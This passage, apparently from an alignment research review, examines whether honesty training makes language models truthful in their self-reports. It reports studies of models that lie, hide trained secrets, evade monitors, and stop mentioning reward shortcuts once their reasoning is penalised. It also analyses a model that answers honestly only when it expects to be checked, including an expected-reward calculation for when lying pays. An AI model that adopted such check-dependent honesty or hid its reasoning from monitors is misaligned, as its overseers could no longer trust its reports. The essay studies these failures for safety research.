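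To check whether the model had the information to identify the false answers as false, the researchers selected 34 persuasive wrong answers and tried to read the right answer from the model's internal activity. A simple classifier succeeded 74% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, so the model often seemed to have the correct information. Training on these answers slightly increased the use of official framing but did not affect results on MASK. Telling the model to act as a deceiver had no consistent effect.

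Training a model on a false answer is therefore not enough to teach it a general habit of lying, and by the same reasoning, training it on a true one may not teach it honesty. However, this experiment used only one kind of hidden knowledge, and training on other falsehoods can have wider effects. In Vaugrante and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4.1 models trained on wrong trivia answers became harmful in unrelated conversations. Perhaps a model treats an obviously wrong answer as misbehaviour and a doubtful guess about a blogger as an ordinary mistake, but no one has shown that this explains the difference.

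Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested transfer more closely in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They collected lies that open-weight models told in 12 settings, such as denying an ability, agreeing with a mistaken user or giving a false reason for an answer. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer "Did you lie?" on half of the lie types and withheld the rest from training. On the trained types, AUROC, a ranking score where guessing gives 0.5, rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the withheld types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking a model without this fine-tuning.

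Training on more kinds of lies did not help. Transfer seemed to depend on surface similarity. Training on cases where a model denied that it could draw pictures with text characters helped with cases where it pretended to be bad at chess, but training on factual lies did not help with lies told in a role. In a separate test without fine-tuning, models were better at judging whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than whether they had lied themselves.

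These results do not directly contradict the success of self-report fine-tuning. Hopkins and colleagues trained models to recognise a lie and give a one-letter verdict, whereas self-report fine-tuning is supposed to make a model willing to admit what it already knows. They accept that other kinds of fine-tuning might make models more honest about their lies. They also tried a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, but it already scored 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt, so there was too little room for improvement to draw a conclusion.

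The experiments suggest that not all training on truthful answers strengthens a general trait of honesty. Transfer was best when researchers trained a model to be truthful in situations where it would otherwise have lied, and even then many lies remained.

### Showing that a model is lying

All of this depends on identifying lies correctly. Hopkins and colleagues also compared neutral answers with answers under pressure. When GPT-5 reviewed the resulting labels with access to the right answers, it changed about a quarter of them. Some apparent lies may have been random changes of answer. A model playing a company spokesperson might have taken on that character's beliefs. And a model that picked an answer because of a star printed beside it may have left the star out of its explanation because it could not tell that the star had influenced it.

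Smith and Chughtai (2025) argue that such problems affect many ways of detecting deception, including asking a model whether it has just lied. A model trained to say that the sky is green might be lying, but it might also have come to believe it or have learned the sentence as a reflex, so this case tests honesty only if the model is lying.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) examined seven families of models that researchers had trained to hide something. For most families, they found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. Even without such training, Llama-3.3-70B, the model on which AuditBench and the main introspection adapter are built, falsely admitted to hidden goals or similar misconduct on 17% to 27% of yes-or-no questions. A correct confession from one of its variants may therefore be right only by coincidence.

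To get better examples, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models that discuss a secret in their written reasoning but deny it in their replies. In one family, the model infers the user's gender but denies knowing it. The researchers also checked that the models used the secret in new tasks that did not ask about it.

They then compared how well detectors caught prompted lies and lies learned in training. For three detectors that do not use the written reasoning, median accuracy fell from 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies to 0.50–0.65 on trained ones, where guessing gives 0.50. One of the three measures a model's internal activity after someone asks it "Did you lie?" It worked well when a prompt told the original model to hide the user's gender, but poorly when the model had been trained to hide it. Because the secret was the same, the training itself seems to have made the lie harder to detect.

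These detectors do not rely on what a model admits, so the result does not show that self-report fine-tuning would fail similarly. But self-report fine-tuning got its best scores on secrets placed in a prompt, and a goal that emerged in training would be more like the cases where the detectors struggled. Anthropic's increase from 27% to 52% is therefore more relevant, since most of its test settings involved models trained to lie.

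A detector that read the models' reasoning still scored 0.82, but the researchers had used that same reasoning to confirm that the models were lying. As Cooney and colleagues point out, anyone who proves that a model believes the opposite of what it says has already detected the lie by some other means. Such tests can therefore include only lies that researchers can confirm from other evidence, so they would exclude a model that hid its goal in every setting, including its written reasoning.

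## Models that are honest only where they can be checked, and questions without a settled answer

In every experiment so far, someone could check the withheld facts. A capable model may realise this and report those facts truthfully only for that reason. It would then score well on every withheld category but could still misreport its goals.

### Two models with the same scores

Two models might both aim to gain their users' approval and know that they do. The honest model answers questions about itself with what it believes. The pleasing model follows Christiano's instrumental policy, giving the answers that will please its supervisor, taking into account what the supervisor can find out.

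| Question | Can anyone check? | Honest model | Pleasing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often do you give way to pushback? | Yes, and the supervisor has the answer | 30% of the time | 30% of the time |
| Did the hint change your answer? | Yes, by removing the hint | Yes | Yes |
| What are you trying to achieve? | No | Approval | Helping people |

Rewards for the pushback question cannot separate these models. Withholding the question about the hint also fails to separate them if the pleasing model treats its answer as checkable, since anyone could rerun the prompt without the hint. It would then answer truthfully, and the experimenter would record successful transfer, but that result would not show whether the model reports its goals honestly. A withheld fact exposes the pleasing model only if the model treats that fact as uncheckable.

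Most of the withheld categories described so far are weak tests for models that are honest only where they can be checked. Researchers routinely publish measurements of exam accuracy, pushback and the effects of hints, and models are trained on those publications. Implanted aims are more promising, since a model may not suspect that anyone wrote its aim down.

A model can end up like this without being a schemer. In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano notes that a model can learn to tell people what they want to hear without making long-term plans or understanding its training. He therefore expected simple forms of the instrumental policy to appear well before models that strategically deceive their developers.

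A simple calculation shows how training could favour the habit. Suppose a false but welcome answer earns an extra reward b, and costs a penalty c if a check exposes it, which happens with probability p. On average, the false answer pays if:

b > p × c

If a model gains b = 0.2 from a false answer its supervisor prefers and loses c = 1 when the falsehood is exposed, lying raises its expected reward whenever the chance of exposure is below 20%. For questions about the model's goals, that chance is close to zero, so even a slight preference by the supervisor would be enough to make lying the better-rewarded choice. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses AI agents that earn reward for completing a mission and lose some when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. Baum argues that agents able to recognise safety training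 can learn to follow the rules only during that training, and that further training can make them less safe by making them better at evading the monitor. This argument is about incentives and doesn't establish how often real models behave this way.

Models sometimes consider whether they will be caught. OpenAI has published the written reasoning of a model that was told not to use code for its calculations. The model considered whether its overseers could tell if it did, concluded that they would see the code run, and decided to obey. This example doesn't show whether models also consider the risk of being caught before they describe themselves.

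### Telling the model that nobody can check

Experimenters could test for the instrumental policy by telling a model that nobody can check its answer and then secretly checking it. The following design is a proposal:

1. Choose a withheld fact that the experimenter knows but that sounds uncheckable, such as an implanted aim. Tell the model which answer its developers hope to hear.
2. In half of the conversations, tell the model that the developers will compare its answer with their records. In the other half, tell it that no records exist and nobody can check.
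3. Score both sets of answers against the records.
4. Do this before and after honesty training on other categories.

The result of interest is the difference between the two conditions:

checking gap = accuracy when told of a check − accuracy when told that no check is possible

In an invented example, the model initially scores 70% for honesty when it expects a check and 50% when it does not. After training, it scores 90% and 52%, so the gap grows from 20 to 38 percentage points. An experiment that tested the model only when it expected a check would have shown a 20-point gain in honesty, but the gain was only 2 points when it did not. Scores of 90% and 88% would be much better, because the model would be almost as honest when it did not expect a check.

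A gap between the two conditions can arise without dishonesty, because a model may simply take more care when it expects its answers to be checked. Experimenters could estimate the effect of this extra care by asking, under the same conditions, equally difficult questions for which no answer is more welcome than another.

If there is no gap, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may not have believed what it was told. One safeguard is to deliberately train another model to follow the instrumental policy and confirm that the test catches it. But that model might be more likely to believe what it is told than the one being tested. The test also becomes less convincing with use, because later models can read about it.

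### Rewarding plausible answers

A supervisor who has no correct answers for a category of questions can still give feedback on it. In Christiano's translation example, a supervisor who speaks no French asks whether a sentence's author is angry or sad, and the model replies that "en colère" means "angry". The supervisor can tell that this isn't the kind of answer they wanted, and can reward a reply that gives a reason for thinking the author is sad, even without knowing whether the reply is right.

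Christiano suggested adding consistency checks. The supervisor could penalise a claim about tone that fits badly with the sentence's literal meaning, or ask about the same expression in several contexts and compare the replies. A model that passes these checks either tells the truth or makes up answers convincing enough to pass. Since the supervisor also requires true answers about grammar and definitions, Christiano hoped that telling the truth everywhere would be the easiest policy for a model to learn. He put the chance of a strongly positive result at about 50%.

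One commenter on Christiano's post put the chance of a negative result above 80%. The commenter argued that rewarding plausible answers has usually produced answers that are plausible but not necessarily correct, and that complete honesty would fit the training, but so would a coherent story that is often wrong, or anything in between. Christiano replied that staying coherent under every check takes so much work that few alternatives to the truth would pass. Both agreed that a negative result would count against relying on generalisation, but not against helping people to check more answers themselves.

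Later experiments give the commenter some support. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested ways to get a model's judgement of what is true without correct labels for the task. One method searches the model's internal activity for a signal that takes opposite values for a claim and its denial, as a signal for truth should. Another learns from easy labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that what it learns will carry over to harder subjects.

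The researchers applied these methods to politicians' statements and similar claims that had labels for both factual correctness and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about factual correctness, all the methods except one group of ensembles gave results that matched political leaning better. Political leaning can also pass a consistency check, because a claim and its denial often belong to opposite camps. In maths problems, mentioning a character who agreed with one of the solutions lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. These tests used Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now old model, and concerned facts about the world rather than about the model itself. They still show that consistency alone doesn't identify the truth, and that a signal learned on easy facts can track something other than truth.

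Plausibility is a particularly risky standard for questions about goals. People expect an AI assistant to say "I try to be helpful", while "I try to get high scores from graders" might look like a malfunction. A supervisor who rewarded the more plausible reply would be training the instrumental policy on the category of questions that matters. They could instead reward only the form of the answer, accepting any reply that names an aim and explains what it would lead the model to do. This teaches the model what kind of answer to give, but a false answer can take that form as easily as a true one.

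Consistency checks could also penalise honest reports. Perez and Long point out that a model's states may vary with its context, so reports that contradict each other across contexts might each be true.

Perez and Long also describe how such training could change the fact being reported. If training rewards a model both for being truthful and for saying that it has a certain preference, the model can satisfy both demands by acquiring the preference. A developer might welcome this if the preference were a good one, but the report would no longer be evidence about the model before this training. They note that a report that goes against the pressure is still informative. If the model still says that it lacks the preference, the original model probably lacked it too.

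### Penalties that teach silence

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which supervision changed what a model disclosed. A penalty for shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The case occurred in a small training run that was not part of any production model.

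Over the run, terms for such shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts grew in line with those signs, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is probably why it mentioned them less in the first run.

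The same thing could happen with self-reports, although they differ from written reasoning in being answers to questions about the model. A developer who penalised a model for admitting to an unwelcome goal might get fewer admissions without changing the goal. Google could discover the problem because shortcuts leave traces in the solutions, but a goal has no comparable second source of evidence. Dragan and Popa cite the incident as a reason Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

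A model's written reasoning may not always be reliable, even if it isn't scored in training. Baum argues that rewarding results alone can still favour motivated reasoning. Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro does this better than any model current in October 2026, and nobody knew this when it came out because the test did not yet exist. This matters for experiments that use a model's written reasoning to confirm that it is lying.

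### Trained denials

Developers may also train a fixed answer to a question that nobody can settle. DeTure (2026), in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, studied how 115 models responded to questions about their preferences and experience in 4,595 conversations. In each conversation, the model said what creative writing prompt it would choose purely for its own enjoyment, responded to it, and then rated the quality of its "thinking" on 16 scales, such as automatic to intentional.

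Models denied having preferences in 11.4% of the opening replies and denied having experience in 18.0% of the surveys. Most models rarely did either, but rates varied widely. GPT-5.1 made denials in 5% of opening replies and 85% of surveys, while models in the Qwen 3.5 family made them in 82% to 95% of both. A denial in the opening reply was the best predictor of a later one.

The evidence does not establish DeTure's conclusions that developers have trained models to misrepresent themselves and that such models cannot be trusted to report accurately on anything else. DeTure inferred the training from the replies, and nobody knows whether the denials of experience are false. Neither choosing a story idea on request nor picking whichever poem subject comes first shows a lasting preference. The survey also opened with a summary of recent research on introspection, which may have encouraged some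 models to claim experiences. DeTure wrote the paper with Claude, and Claude models were among those tested.

It is also uncertain whether a trained denial makes a model's other reports less honest. DeTure relies on cases where narrow training on bad behaviour spread widely. But in the experiment on bloggers' gender, training on false answers had nearly the same effects as training on true ones. There seems to be better reason to worry that, if a developer has trained a stock answer about goals, honesty training on other subjects may leave it in place. Good scores on those subjects would not reveal it. Such a case would fail the condition that earlier training has shaped the withheld and target answers to a similar degree.

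Perez and Long propose several ways to limit such influences. During training on human feedback, software could detect replies in which the model describes its own desires or experiences and discard them, so that training neither rewards nor penalises them. Perez and Long would treat disputed claims such as "AIs can never be conscious" the same way, but would still reward the model for stating uncontroversial facts, such as the results of a survey of philosophers.

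Text from the earlier stage of training is harder to handle. Developers could remove documents that mention consciousness or feelings, but the model might then be unable to discuss them. It would also be less useful to customers, and training a second large model just for this would be very expensive. Perez and Long suggest leaving such documents until late in training and saving a copy of the model before it reaches them. Alternatively, developers could label every document according to whether it might distort self-reports, then put the "non-distorting" label before every question to the model. Perez and Long do not consider this foolproof, because the model uses the same weights for both kinds of text.

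These measures would work less well for goals. Much of the text about people describes what they want, so a filter would have to remove a great deal. Even if developers discard every self-report, feedback that rewards the model's other behaviour can still change both its goals and what it says about them.

### Several goals that fit the same behaviour

The failures so far have involved a fact that the model misreports. When a model is asked about its goals, there may be no definite fact to report. Suppose that throughout a model's training, the correct answer was also the one that pleased the user and earned the reward. Everything the model did would then fit three goals: being correct, pleasing the user and earning reward. These goals would lead to different answers only in situations that training never included.

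| Situation | If the goal is correctness | If the goal is approval | If the goal is reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: the user and the grader both favour the correct answer | Correct answer | Correct answer | Correct answer |
| The user favours a mistaken answer and the grader does not | Correct answer | Mistaken answer | Correct answer |
| A faulty grader favours a mistaken answer and the user does not | Correct answer | Correct answer | Mistaken answer |

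Whether the question "Which of these is your goal?" has an answer depends partly on which view of goals is right. If goals are dispositions, researchers can stage the last two situations and see what the model does. Suppose they find that it resists a mistaken user 60% of the time and exploits a faulty grader 30% of the time, and that both rates change with the wording. None of the three goals would then describe its behaviour well, and the most accurate report would list what it does under which conditions.

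If goals are internal states, researchers would have to look inside the network to identify them. They might find that an estimate of the user's approval drives the model's answers. But the model never had to tell correctness, approval and reward apart, so it might have a single internal signal that responds to all three. Accidents of training, such as the order of the examples, could determine which of the three the signal followed in a new situation.

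This complicates another of Perez and Long's checks. They would trust a self-report more if models that differed only in such accidents all gave the same one. But those models could report different goals because they have different goals. Researchers would need to compare the models' behaviour in conflicts like those in the table before treating the disagreement as a sign of unreliability.

A third view treats goals as interpretations of a model's behaviour. On this view, the best description of a model's goal is the one that most successfully explains and predicts what the model does. If "wants correctness" and "wants approval" do equally well across all the situations that matter, there is no further fact about which is right, and a self-report that favoured one over the other would be unjustified.

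On any of these views, the honest reply may sometimes be that nothing settles the question. Experiments with withheld facts give a model little practice at saying so, because researchers choose the categories for their known answers.

### Confidence about undecidable questions

Canavan and colleagues tested whether methods for extracting a model's judgements can indicate when a question has no decidable answer. They mixed solutions to school maths problems with political statements about what ought to be done. A good method would give correct solutions very high scores for truth, incorrect ones very low scores, and the political statements scores in between.

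They measured the share of the variation in scores that came from the maths questions. If a method gave decisive scores on maths and middling ones on politics, the share would be close to 100%. If it was equally decisive about both, the share would be about 50%. Some methods were good at distinguishing correct from incorrect maths, with AUROC above 0.8, but every method that used no labels for the task scored below 60%, meaning its scores were about as decisive on disputed political questions as on arithmetic.

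The test used Llama 3.1 70B, and Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture was unrealistic. They did not test methods that fine-tune the model, and a chatbot might state its doubts in words even when its internal scores are decisive. The results are still a warning for self-reports, because a method can be accurate on questions that have an answer without identifying the ones that don't.

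Researchers could adapt the idea by withholding a category of questions about the model that they know to be unanswerable. They could ask about a preference that changes whenever they reword the choice, and mark the report correct if the model says it has no stable preference. They would have to mix in questions about stable preferences, because otherwise a model could score perfectly by disclaiming everything, as Opus 5 nearly did.

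### Reading internal activity

The main reply to these difficulties is that questions researchers can't check now may become checkable later. If researchers could read a model's beliefs and aims from its internal activity, they could compare its self-reports against them. Perez and Long propose a similar check for reports of pain, which would look for evidence that a plausibly related internal state, such as a prediction of low reward, partly caused the report.

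Anthropic has built a tool that translates internal activity into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. One turns a pattern of activity into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the pattern from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction:

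variance explained = 1 − (average squared error ÷ variance of the original activity)

A value of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than the average pattern, and 1 means it is perfect. The trained tools reached 0.6 to 0.8. After an initial round of training on text summaries, the method needs no labels for what the model believes, so it relies less on generalising from known facts to unknown ones.

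The tool could help with the proposed experiment on checking, which depends on whether the model believes that nobody will check. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool's descriptions sometimes indicated that the model suspected a test when it had not said so. These signs appeared more often in tests than in real use, and less often when researchers made the tests more realistic, as one would expect if the tool was detecting real suspicion. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that they have no ground truth to confirm this, because nobody can observe the model's beliefs directly.

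The tool also seems to help identify a model's aims. AI agents investigated the version of Claude that Anthropic's researchers had trained to seek high scores from reward models. Agents with the tool found the root cause of its behaviour more effectively than agents with other methods, and they could do so without seeing its training data. However, this is another success with an aim that researchers had implanted.

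The descriptions are not reliable enough to serve as an answer key. They can include invented details, such as a particular king when the text mentioned only the dynasty. The general theme is usually right, and a claim that recurs over several neighbouring words is more likely to be true. But a description can score well on reconstruction without meaning what it appears to mean.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested some descriptions by editing them and checking whether the model's output changed. While Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, the tool indicated that the model planned to end on "rabbit". They edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted the change back into internal activity and added it to the network. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time. This is good evidence that the original description captured something that influenced the output,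 although it also missed or distorted part of it.

A planned rhyme is a much easier target than a goal because it concerns one word, and the next line shows whether the reading was right. A goal may influence thousands of conversations without being prominent at any one moment, but the tool describes the activity at a single layer and a single word. To trust its readings of goals, researchers would first have to test it on goals they already know, then assume that its accuracy carries over to goals they don't. Even an accurate reading might not identify the model's goal. If the network has one signal for correctness, approval and reward together, the tool might accurately translate it as "a good answer", which would not show which of the three the model would pursue when they conflict.
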